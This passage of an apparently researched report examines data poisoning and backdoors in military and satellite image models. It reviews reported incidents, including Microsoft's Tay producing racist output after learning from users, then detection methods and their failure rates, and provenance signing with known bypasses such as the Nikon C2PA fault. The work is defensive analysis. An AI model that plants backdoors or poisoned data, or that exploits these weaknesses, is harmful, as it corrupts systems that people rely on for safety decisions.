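| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Researchers measured how outsiders could alter web datasets | No | Text and captioned images |
| Pravda network, 2014–2025 | Pro-Kremlin sites planted links and claims in Wikipedia | Yes, but its effect on models is less clear | Text |
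| Warfarin, 2018 | Researchers poisoned a model that predicts drug doses | No | Patient records |

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the clearest example of real people changing a real model's behaviour through its data. Within 16 hours of its launch it was producing racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down. But Tay learned directly from strangers while talking to them, and no military recogniser described in public sources works that way.

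Hershkovitz cites investigations that found more than 1,900 links to Pravda network sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about half of them in Russian. This is strong evidence that the network's links entered Wikipedia. The primer then states that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", and supports this partly by noting that chatbots gave no warning when asked about the network's claims. The missing warning does not establish that a model learned the claims in training, because some chatbots search the web before they answer and could have found the pages that way.

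In the warfarin experiment, the poisoned model changed the recommended dose for three quarters of patients, by an average of 93%. The attack took place only in a study, so no patient received a wrong dose. Hershkovitz lists the experiment under real-world cases but describes it in the text as a research demonstration.

Elsewhere the primer goes further and claims that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and other groups linked to states. But it names no incident, victim or contractor, and the footnote cites mostly academic work, including a laboratory study of attacks on database software and an early paper on backdoors.

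The chapter on military systems describes what poisoning "can" do, such as making a detector miss enemy forces or identify friendly ones as hostile, but gives no instance of either. Its best-known illustration, a sticker that made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit, comes from an experiment on a model trained with clean data, so it shows evasion rather than poisoning. Hershkovitz also argues that satellite classifiers are especially exposed because neither people nor other sensors can check their results. This is too strong, at least for large objects on the ground, because The Washington Post's reporters checked Iranian satellite pictures against another satellite system and older images.

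The absence of a military case from one list is weak evidence that none has happened. An armed force that discovered poisoned data in a targeting model would have good reason to keep quiet, since by announcing it they would reveal to the attacker that the attack had worked and to everyone else where the model was weak. The attacker would also want secrecy, at least while the model remained in use. If the poisoning had created a backdoor and no sensor had yet encountered its trigger, the victim might not know about it.

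## Tests of methods that look for poisoned images and models

A developer who has no record of where a picture came from can examine its pixels and label, or test the model trained on it. Researchers have published many such checks, mostly for classifiers of small pictures of everyday things. Very few groups, TNO among them, have tried one on military images.

### AutoDetect

Liezenga and colleagues wanted a check that needs only the images, so that it works whatever detector the developer plans to train. They built it around an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short for an exact copy. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs becomes good at rebuilding skies, roads and cars but tends to do badly on a garish printed patch, because it has seen nothing like it. AutoDetect works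 as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on everyday photographs from COCO.
2. Let it rebuild some clean images from the dataset under examination, and record the error at every pixel.
3. Slide a window of 25 by 25 pixels across each image and average the error inside it. Each position of the window is a slice.
4. Fit a bell curve to the errors of all these slices.
5. For each image under test, calculate the slice errors in the same way and keep only the largest. Flag the image if that error lies beyond a chosen percentile of the curve. The team suggests the 95th or higher.

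The slices matter because a patch is small. Suppose the error is 40 (in arbitrary units) on the patch and 10 elsewhere. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels covers 0.6% of a 320-by-320 image, so it raises the whole image's average error only from 10 to about 10.2, while a slice that lies exactly over the patch has an error of 40.

To compare AutoDetect with other methods, the team used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of poisoned images that a method catches against the share of clean images that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging an image moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

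| Dataset | AutoDetect | TRACE | PAD | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilCivVeh (military vehicles) | 0.941 | – | 0.902 | 0.538 |
| COCO | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| VOC2007 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.725 | 0.555 |

PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where cameras are used to find flaws in nearly identical products. The team dropped three other methods from that field after they scored about 0.5 on COCO. PAD, which finds and removes patches, was so slow that the team ran it on only a tenth of COCO and a quarter of VOC2007. TRACE looks for triggers in the way a trained detector responds. Its scores in the table come from a different paper and are for a YOLO detector. With another type of detector, it scored only 0.774 on VOC, so the comparison showing AutoDetect slightly ahead of TRACE is only rough.

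The test conditions also suited AutoDetect. The patch was the same size as a slice, and performance usually peaks when the two match. With the same slices and a patch of 15 by 15 pixels, AUROC on COCO fell to 0.527, barely better than guessing. Smaller slices raised it to 0.831, but a developer doesn't know the size of the attacker's patch in advance. For patches of 10 by 10 pixels, AUROC never rose above 0.632. A picture of a banana with a white border was harder to find than a colourful square or a chessboard.

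Liezenga and colleagues suggest that very small patches may not matter because they might be too small to poison a detector. It isn't clear from their attack tests that patches of any size had an effect, so the tests don't settle this.

That doubt about the patch also matters for AutoDetect. If wrong labels did most of the damage in TNO's attack, as the team suspects, then AutoDetect looks for the less harmful part, the patch. It doesn't check labels, so it would not flag an ordinary photograph of a tank labelled "truck". The team also did not remove the flagged images and retrain a detector to see whether it improved.

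Each picture in the test appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half the test set was poisoned. On VOC2007, AutoDetect judged 95% of the images correctly. That accuracy is much less useful when poisoned images are rare, as a calculation below shows.

### What human inspectors notice

Another option is to have people inspect the pictures. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT*, in the experiment mentioned earlier. The 48 professional annotators came from three labelling companies. Each received 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, 100 of them poisoned, and had to decide whether each picture and its label were in order. The set had 16 versions, one for each kind of attack, and three annotators inspected each version.

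| What the attacker changed | Kinds of attack | Poisoned pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8% |
| The picture and the label | 10 | 11% |
| Only the picture | 5 | More than 86% |

The professional annotators also rejected about 9% of the clean pictures. Someone who rejected a tenth of the pictures at random would have missed 90% of the poisoned ones, so the annotators did hardly better than chance on clean-label attacks.

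CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that resolution and subject might change the result. Larger pictures could make some alterations easier to see. But false labels were probably easier to spot in this test than they would be in military images. Anyone can tell a frog from a lorry, but it takes training to tell two types of camouflaged Russian tank apart in a thermal image, and an inspector who can't do so won't notice when one is labelled as the other.

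### When the trusted pictures aren't clean

Many automatic checks need a trusted reference set, a small collection of images whose origin and labels someone has verified independently. AutoDetect used 99 such images for the military vehicles. Zeng and colleagues tested how five other methods perform when their reference sets contain poisoned images.

| Method and purpose | Size of trusted set | Result with a clean set | Bad images added | Result afterwards |
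|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 100 | Catches 99.95% | 1 | Catches 3% |
| MNTD, finds backdoored models | 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 | 10 | AUROC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 1,000 | 19% attack success | 30 | 63% attack success |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 1,000 | 13% attack success | 8 | 82% attack success |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 100 | 91% accuracy | 20 | 82% accuracy |

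Methods that rely on a trusted set of pictures use that set as their definition of normal. If the set includes a picture with a white square, a method that looks for departures from normal may accept white squares everywhere. A removal method retrains the model on the trusted set to erase the backdoor, so a picture in the set with the trigger and the false label teaches the model the backdoor again.

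Only I-BAU was tested with less than 1% of its trusted set poisoned, so the experiment does not support Han and colleagues' conclusion that this little poisoning makes all five methods collapse. Even with a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, MW-Net still did much better than ordinary training, which reached 70%. The alarming results are those for the frequency detector and I-BAU.

Suppose that 1% of a source is poisoned, and that inspectors with the error rates above approve 100 pictures from it as a trusted set. The chance that the set contains at least one poisoned picture is about 11% if the poisoned pictures have false labels, and about 61% if their labels are correct and only the pixels are altered. An army could avoid this problem by photographing captured vehicles itself and having its own experts label the pictures. But pictures taken in a depot may look different from those in the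 archive, and a check could mistake that difference for poisoning.

Zeng and colleagues propose a method, Meta-Sift, that picks the trusted set automatically. It splits a dataset in two so that a model trained on one part makes the largest possible errors on the other. Poisoned pictures follow different patterns from clean ones, so they should end up together in the second part. In their tests, all the pictures it selected as clean were clean. Han and colleagues later used its ranking to remove the 1,000 most suspicious pictures from CIFAR-10, which removed at most about 105 of 500 poisoned ones. The results are compatible because picking 1,000 clean pictures out of 50,000 is much easier than finding every poisoned one.

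### SAGE

Han and colleagues designed SAGE to work with a much smaller reference set. It also uses images that an expert has confirmed to be poisoned, which most checks discard.

SAGE first turns each picture into 256 numbers, using a network trained on a separate dataset to give similar numbers to pictures of the same class. It then compares every unchecked picture *i* with each verified picture *j* and calculates a similarity *s*ᵢⱼ, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers point in the same direction. The estimated chance that picture *i* is poisoned is

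*p*ᵢ = Σⱼ exp(*τ s*ᵢⱼ) *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*τ s*ᵢⱼ)

where *g*ⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a confirmed clean picture. The number *τ* controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE discards the picture if *p*ᵢ is at least 0.5.

The standard reference set had 22 pictures: 20 clean ones, two from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones. As an illustration, suppose *τ* = 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean pictures. The poisons contribute 2 × e⁹ ≈ 16,200 and the clean pictures 20 × e⁵ ≈ 3,000, so *p* is about 0.84 and the picture is removed. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, *p* would be about 0.42 and the picture would be kept. SAGE fits no parameters to the 22 pictures, so it can't overfit them.

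The team tested SAGE on classifiers, using CIFAR-10 with 500 of its 50,000 pictures poisoned and all labels correct. Against attacks that make the model misclassify one chosen picture, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average and discarded between about 270 and 510 clean ones. With SAGE, attacks that had succeeded in 15 to 100% of trials succeeded in at most 5%. Another method, EPIC, discarded more than 19,000 pictures in some of the same tests.

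Results against backdoors were weaker. One backdoor, Narcissus, had its success rate fall from 91% to 13%, but another still worked 46% of the time, down from 94%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned pictures, but this still cut the success rate of the one attack tested there from 30% to 10%.

The difficulty for a military developer is finding and confirming the first two poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert would have to examine about 200 pictures on average to find two. If 500 frames in an archive of five million were poisoned, the expert would have to examine about 20,000, each with careful forensic work, because ordinary inspection misses most altered pictures. SAGE therefore seems more useful for cleaning up after somebody has discovered an attack than for discovering one.

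The method also requires the poisoned images to resemble each other. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could deliberately make them different, though this would probably weaken the attack. They did not test this, and they did not try the method with a supposedly clean set that contained poisoned images or on an object detector.

### Five hundred frames among five million

If AutoDetect made both kinds of error equally often, its 95% accuracy on VOC2007 would mean roughly that it catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A check with those error rates could be applied to a hypothetical archive of five million frames, the size of the Avengers Labs collection, of which 500 are poisoned.

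The check catches 475 of the 500 poisoned frames. It also flags 5% of the 4,999,500 clean frames, which is 249,975. Of the 250,450 flagged frames, about one in 527 is poisoned. In a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, about 95% of the same check's flags would be correct.

A person who spent ten seconds on each flagged frame would need almost 700 hours to check them all, and might not recognise the poisoned ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01%. SAGE's rate in its better tests was between 0.5% and 1%, which would still mean at least 25,000 false alarms.

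The developer could skip the review and delete everything the check flags. This would remove only 5% of the five million frames, but the false alarms wouldn't be spread evenly across them. AutoDetect flags images that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly, which may include the unusual vehicles, nets and improvised armour that developers most want a model to learn. Deleting the flagged frames would also leave 25 poisoned ones behind, and nobody knows whether 25 are enough to matter in an archive of this size, for the reasons given earlier in the comparison of shares and absolute numbers.

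Grouping the flags by source helps a lot if the poisoned frames are concentrated in a few sources. If the archive has 10,000 drone flights with 500 frames each, a clean flight produces about 25 false alarms.

| How the 500 poisoned frames are spread | Flags expected in each affected flight |
|---|---|
| All in one flight | 475 |
| 50 in each of 10 flights | 70 |
| 10 in each of 50 flights | 34 |
| 1 in each of 500 flights | 26 |

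If false alarms were random, hardly any clean flight would have more than about 45 flags, so the attacker in the first two rows would stand out. The attacker in the third row would be hard to distinguish from the several hundred clean flights that had as many flags by chance. Grouping does not help in the last row, but that attacker would need access to 500 separate flights.

In practice, false alarms cluster by flight, because frames from one flight look alike. A flight over a snow-covered scrapyard might have nearly every frame flagged. In the extreme case, the 5% of frames flagged by mistake would make up 500 entire flights. Someone could check a few frames from each of those flights in a day or two, instead of looking through a quarter of a million frames one at a time.

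The same method works for labels. If a check compares labels with a model's predictions, the developer can count the disagreements for each annotator. An annotator who falsifies one class should have unusually many disagreements in that class. All of this requires a reliable record of which crew filmed each frame and who labelled it.

### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A developer who downloads a pretrained model often has no training images to check. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, set out to build tools for this situation. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme began in 2020 with detecting poisoned models and from 2022 also covered repairing them. Finding poisoned images in a dataset was outside the initial scope, though the teams explored it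 a little.

NIST and other testers trained collections of clean and backdoored models. Competing teams submitted programs to tell the two kinds apart, and the testers ran the programs on models the teams had not seen.

Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without showing it any pictures. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches, for each class, for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model give that answer whatever the picture shows. If a tiny change is enough for "truck" while every other class needs a large one, that change may be a trigger.

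The best published trigger-inversion results for object detectors were an AUROC of 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in 2023, both from a team led by Purdue University. An AUROC of 0.96 means that a backdoored detector had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a clean one. These are good results, and unlike most in this field, they come from tests that the inventors didn't run. However, the testers made every backdoor themselves, and exactly half of the models in one collection of 288 street-sign classifiers were backdoored. The rare-event problem applies to models too, so someone who screens a thousand downloads of which one is backdoored will mostly find false alarms.

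Some false alarms may still point to a real weakness. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from unpoisoned data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. An attacker could exploit these without planting anything, and a defender who finds one can't easily tell whether carelessness or sabotage caused it.

Trigger inversion also assumes a small, consistent trigger. It works poorly when an attacker uses several triggers for one class, and plain mislabelling has no trigger to invert. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, similarly reports that many established methods work against a patch that is the same every time, but work poorly against triggers that vary from picture to picture and backdoors inherited from a pretrained model.

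The research institute SRI did well in the repair tests on street-sign classifiers. Its program compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 clean ones and corrects that activity where necessary. Attacks then succeeded 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 96%. Removing suspicious parameters instead left a success rate of 24% and an accuracy of 71%. But SRI's program had learned from a collection of similar models, which a developer with one suspicious detector does not have. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

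### Established defences on satellite models

Islam and colleagues tested eight established defences on the backdoored land-cover classifiers described earlier, which labelled any Sentinel-2 image "river" if it had a bright square in the corner. They tried each defence against nine sizes of square.

When the square was in all 13 bands, Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, found the backdoor in 5 of 9 cases for one type of network and did worse for the others. Four other methods together succeeded in 6 of 36 cases. Fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a network that are barely active on clean pictures and then retrains the rest, failed every time.

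Putting the square in only some of the bands made detection even harder. GangSweep, which uses a second network to reconstruct triggers, found two of nine backdoors when the square was in all bands and none when it was in the six bands most important for recognising rivers. One reason is that Neural Cleanse and similar methods assume a trigger in every band. When the square was in only a few, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a much larger trigger, about as large as for a clean model, so the poisoned model looked clean.

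This can't be the whole explanation, because the methods also mostly failed when the square was in all bands. STRIP sometimes worked against the band-limited attack, although the study's abstract says that no method could defend against it. STRIP overlays other pictures on a suspicious one and checks whether the model's answer stays oddly constant. It succeeded in three of nine cases for the important bands and five of nine for the others. But it works while the model is in use and needs a picture with the trigger in it, so it would not have warned the developer beforehand.

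Results were better when the developer already knew which class the attacker had chosen. The team added the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures, kept the correct labels and retrained the model. In the best case, this reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 10%, but the rate mostly stayed very high when the trigger was in the six important bands.

These tests used the simplest kind of backdoor, and the defences had worked well on ordinary photographs. A clean result from any of these defences may therefore be only weak evidence that a satellite model has no backdoor. The work discussed here includes no comparable tests on overhead object detectors, radar images or real military systems.

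### Fine-tuning on trusted images

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find it might train the model further on trusted images. This would not affect the backdoor in the earlier example of the truck and the tank, because training on clean images doesn't change the parameter *b*. But in real networks a backdoor rarely has its own separate parameters, so further training changes many of the parameters it depends on and may weaken it.

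*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study partly from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, tested four triggers on three types of classifier. The team replaced 10% of the pictures in one class with poisoned ones. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time with several combinations of network and trigger. The team then trained the models for a few more passes on a clean set about a quarter as large as the poisoned one. This disabled most backdoors and hardly changed accuracy, but in one type of network a black-square trigger still succeeded almost 20% of the time.

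Backdoors appear harder to remove from object detectors. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, repeating each test ten times with different images. With either number of images, the disappearance attack still worked more than 40% of the time in most cases. A variant of fine-tuning designed to push the model further from its old parameters gave similar results.

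The disappearance attack came from BadDet+, which requires control of the training. The original BadDet attack needs only poisoned data, yet it generally survived fine-tuning even better when the aim was to make the model misname signs. Someone who supplied images could therefore have planted a backdoor that fine-tuning would not remove.

The two studies used very different amounts of clean data. Truong's team had roughly 650 clean pictures for the smaller of its two datasets and 7,600 for the larger, so detectors might also recover with a few thousand images. But the false-object backdoor in *BadDet* survived fine-tuning on clean VOC images, which suggests that they wouldn't always recover. Fine-tuning on trusted images costs little and probably helps, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that it has worked.

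### SABER

Researchers ran all of these tests on computers, usually with triggers they had pasted in. The US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) partly for this reason. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data.

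SABER aims to assemble a team that attacks AI-equipped military vehicles and drones in realistic exercises, and to develop the tools for doing so. Poisoning is only one of the kinds of attack it covers. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the attackers will have to consider several sensors at once. Bidders asked about a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The attackers will also receive different amounts of information about their targets, to measure how much inside access matters. Such exercises could show whether a painted trigger still works when a second sensor can't detect it, which the experiments described so far don't settle.

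According to the defence association AFCEA, the plan was for four months of preparation followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises on unmanned ground vehicles. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May and said its field tests were still to come. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet.

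## Provenance checks and what each can detect

Provenance checks examine where an image and its label came from and who has changed them since. They don't depend on how an image looks, so they can detect a change to one pixel as easily as a painted-out tank. But they need records that somebody started keeping before the attack, and they reveal nothing about what happened before those records began.

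### Three separate facts

A training image can be wrong in three ways, and any one can occur without the other two. Its pixels are authentic if a camera recorded them and nobody has altered them beyond known processing. Its description is true if it gives the right place, time and event. Its label is correct if the box and class name fit the object.

| Image | Authentic pixels | True description | Correct label |
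|---|---|---|---|
| A drone frame of a wooden tank, logged with the right place and time and labelled "tank" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A photograph of a real tank that an annotator labelled "truck" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Tehran Times' "before" picture of Bahrain, captioned as Qatar, with a box labelled "building" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A tank with slightly altered pixels, labelled "tank" | No | Yes | Yes |
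| An AI-altered flag-raising in a real village, labelled "soldier" | No | Only the place | Roughly |

A digital signature can establish the first fact but not the other two. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that a valid signature doesn't prove a picture's content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The picture of the wooden tank in the first row is the hardest case. Its pixels, place and time are all genuine, so it passes most of the checks below.

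### File fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called the file's fingerprint. Changing one pixel of an image changes about half the bits in a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer calculates an image's fingerprint when the image arrives, stores the fingerprint separately, and calculates it again before training. If the two fingerprints match, nobody has changed the file since the first calculation.

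Published fingerprints expose the swapped web pictures described earlier in the same way, but an image manipulated before its first fingerprint is calculated will always pass. The earlier that calculation happens, the less time an attacker has to alter the image undetected. Calculating the fingerprint on the drone rather than at the archive means that changes made during transmission can also be detected.

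An image's fingerprint also doesn't cover its label, which is usually in a separate file. To protect both, the developer can calculate

*r* = H(H(image) ‖ label ‖ annotator ‖ date)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. Changing "tank" to "truck" then changes *r*, even though the image stays the same.

Fingerprint matching is inconveniently strict for everyday work. When Roboflow resized the US Navy's photograph of the USS Paul Hamilton for Zhousidun, the copy's fingerprint no longer matched that of the Navy's file, although nobody had tampered with the picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that any recompression or change of format has this effect, which pushes users towards looser matching that tolerates such changes. An attacker may be able to make a different picture that passes a looser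 match.

### Signatures from satellites and drones

A digital signature identifies who vouches for a file, which a fingerprint can't do because anyone can calculate one. The signer has two linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key that anyone can have. The signer combines the file's fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the fingerprint. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file.

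A valid signature doesn't prove that the file was authentic when it reached the signer. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes this problem as "garbage in, gospel out". If an attacker tampers with a device's hardware and feeds it a fake video stream, software on the device will sign the fake.

The best-documented system for satellite images is the traceability service for Copernicus, the European programme that runs the Sentinel satellites. The European Space Agency says an authorised archive can register a signed record, or trace, when it creates, copies, deletes or withdraws an image product. The trace lists the product's name, its fingerprint and, for a processed product, the files it was made from. Anyone can check a downloaded product against the traces without an account.

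For Sentinel-2, ESA recommends that traces also cover the separate image files inside a product, so a developer who has only one band can still check it. This helps against the band-limited triggers described earlier, because editing an infrared band would change that band's fingerprint.

A trace records a product's history only from its creation, so data that was wrong or altered before then still gets a valid trace. Public training sets also tend to contain small tiles cut from larger images, and these tiles don't match any trace. To check a tile, a developer has to know which product it came from and cut the same tile from that product again for comparison.

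ESA also describes SITH, a demonstration project that would sign satellite data at every step from source to finished product. An industry-wide framework is further off. The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which writes standards for map data, proposes developing one with other bodies, including a defence working group. It is less clear what commercial operators sign.

There is even less public information about drones. The accounts of the Ukrainian and Russian archives discussed earlier describe vetting, encryption and audits, but not signatures on individual frames. Signing aboard a combat drone would also be hard to do well. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary camera working offline can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that trustworthy signing needs a protected area in the device's hardware. A combat drone often has a poor connection, and the enemy may recover it after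 a crash. If the drone's key still worked, the enemy could use it to sign their own footage until the drone's owner revoked the key and every archive received notice.

### Content Credentials

The most widely supported signing standard for ordinary pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest to the picture, a signed block of data that contains a fingerprint of the picture and can record which device or AI system made it, when and where, and what edits followed. Users see this information as "Content Credentials". C2PA designed the system to be opt-in.

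Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. He later got it to put a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen.

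Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. But cameras not reconnected to Nikon's online service could still sign images, and the common validation tools did not check by default whether a manufacturer had withdrawn a certificate. When Horshack forced the tools to check, his fakes failed.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that the weakness persisted after Nikon formally revoked the certificates, which it dates to November 2025. In an example published in April 2026, Adobe's validator accepted a fake signed by an affected Nikon camera as valid, another validator rejected it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because an online query can reveal which certificates someone is looking at. It also forbids downloadable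 lists of revoked certificates, although the researchers consider them better for privacy. Such a list would also suit an armed force, since a classified training network may have no internet connection.

The team, which included an employee of the US National Security Agency, found three other faults that matter for training data:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a signed picture, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
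- C2PA lets a camera leave some data outside the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with GPS coordinates, so the researchers could move a picture to a false location, and a validator displayed that location without a warning.
- Certificates expire. A picture from an Arizona state government trial validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.

The first two faults affect a picture's description but not its pixels. A developer who used signed coordinates to match a picture with satellite images could therefore start from the wrong place. The third is a problem for any archive that keeps pictures for years. The archive can address it by validating each picture on arrival and storing the result in its own signed records.

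Golaszewski and colleagues also used formal methods, which test a protocol's logic mathematically, and found that a camera and a validator can fail to agree on when a picture was signed. Google has adopted some of their suggestions and version 2.3 of the standard includes some, but version 2.4 addresses none of the remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. Young and colleagues are more optimistic about pictures signed in a well-protected data centre, but both groups regard an ordinary camera's signature as much weaker than it looks.

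Most pictures that developers get through social media have no credentials left to check. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a signed AI-generated video on eight large platforms, and all eight removed the Content Credentials. They tested only one clip with default settings, and some platforms may have changed since. But a later audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, also found large gaps in labelling. A journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. The best two labelled 67%, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC, which maintains a common standard for photo metadata, dates the audit to March 2026 in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* and adds that platforms often read one company's markers and ignore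 another's.

Missing credentials are therefore no sign of manipulation. An attacker can strip the manifest from an AI-generated picture so that it resembles the millions of authentic pictures that also lack one.

### Signing inside the sensor

The Nikon fake entered the camera after the point where light becomes data. In September 2026 Apple announced a system that signs at that point. According to Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Apple Reference Image works in four steps:

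1. During manufacture, the camera sensor creates its own private key, which Apple says never leaves the sensor.
2. When the user takes a picture, the sensor signs the raw pixel values together with a fingerprint of time and device data.
3. A separate secure chip in the phone signs the sensor's signature and some camera settings.
4. The phone sends everything to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, turn the raw data into a normal JPEG picture and sign the result.

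The last step is there because a raw picture needs colour correction and compression before people can use it. If ordinary software on the phone did this, an attacker could alter the picture during processing.

A picture inserted after the sensor would lack the sensor's signature, so the method Horshack used should fail. But a signature cannot show whether a tank is real or wooden. Somebody could also use the phone to photograph a very good print. Apple's servers score how far the sensor can be trusted, but a genuine sensor would have recorded the print faithfully.

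Few of the pictures a developer collects will have this protection. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature is optional, works only with the main camera of the two iPhone 18 Pro models, and would not be available in China at launch. Users in the European Union would be able to view such pictures but not take them.

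### Contributors, edits and labels

Requiring contributors to identify themselves, as eVorog's login does, discourages mass fakery but proves little about the picture. An attacker can steal an account, and a recruited insider can pass the check with their real identity. For training data, identity is mainly useful for grouping images by contributor, and a stable pseudonym works as well as a real name for that.

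A log of every edit and label change can protect the data after they enter the archive. In an append-only log, users can add entries but not change old ones. One way to enforce this is to calculate for each entry

*e*ₜ = H(*e*ₜ₋₁ ‖ recordₜ)

so that every value depends on the one before. Suppose record 500 states that annotator 12 labelled a frame "tank". If somebody later changes this to "truck", *e*₅₀₀ no longer fits, and neither does any value after it. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer should keep a copy of the latest value where that person can't reach it.

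The log can't reveal a label that was false when it was first entered. If annotator 12 wrongly enters "truck", the log records that label with the correct name and date. Somebody has to label the image again to find the false label.

Relabelling is independent only if the second annotator can't see the first label. The second annotator should also work for a different organisation and not use the same model to suggest labels. Even then, both annotators can make the same mistake, such as labelling a decoy as a tank because it looks like one from the drone's angle.

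Relabelling five million frames at one minute each would take more than 83,000 hours, but checking a sample takes far less time. If 1% of an annotator's labels are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For twenty annotators, that means checking 6,000 frames, which takes 100 hours. If only 0.1% of the labels are false, the chance falls to 26%, so the developer should take a larger sample from the classes that matter most. This check can't show whether a false label was a mistake, but several false labels in the same direction by one annotator would justify checking the rest of that person's work.

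### Second sensors, shadows and archives

The checks so far use records about the file, but a developer can also compare the scene with independent evidence about the same place and time. The mapping site Geoawesome recommends comparing a satellite image with earlier and later images, and with images from other kinds of sensor and other companies.

Checking the location is the most familiar method, but AI-altered imagery of flag-raisings in Ukraine passes this check because the locations are accurate. ISW concludes that location can't show whether such a scene is authentic, and that analysts should look closely at the soldiers and flags instead. Likewise, in training data, a correct location is no evidence that a vehicle shown there is real.

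Shadows are more useful because they connect the object with the time. On flat ground,

shadow length = object height / tan(sun's elevation).

A vehicle 2.4 metres high casts a shadow about 4.2 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and 1.4 metres long when it is at 60 degrees. In a drone picture with nine-centimetre pixels, those shadows are about 46 and 15 pixels long. With three-metre pixels, they differ by only about one pixel, which is too little to rely on. ISW noticed inconsistent shadows around some of the inserted soldiers. However, someone who adds a vehicle by hand can draw the right shadow, and a physical decoy casts a real one.

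Checking a picture against weather records can reveal a false date, for example when the picture shows dry ground on a day when other satellites recorded snow. The check doesn't detect objects added to a correctly dated picture.

A second sensor offers the best chance of detecting decoys. A wooden tank may look real in a colour image but show no engine heat in a thermal one, and it should return a weaker radar echo than a steel tank. An army can add heaters and metal reflectors, but they make each decoy more expensive. The second sensor also needs fine enough resolution to show individual vehicles, which Sentinel-2 lacks.

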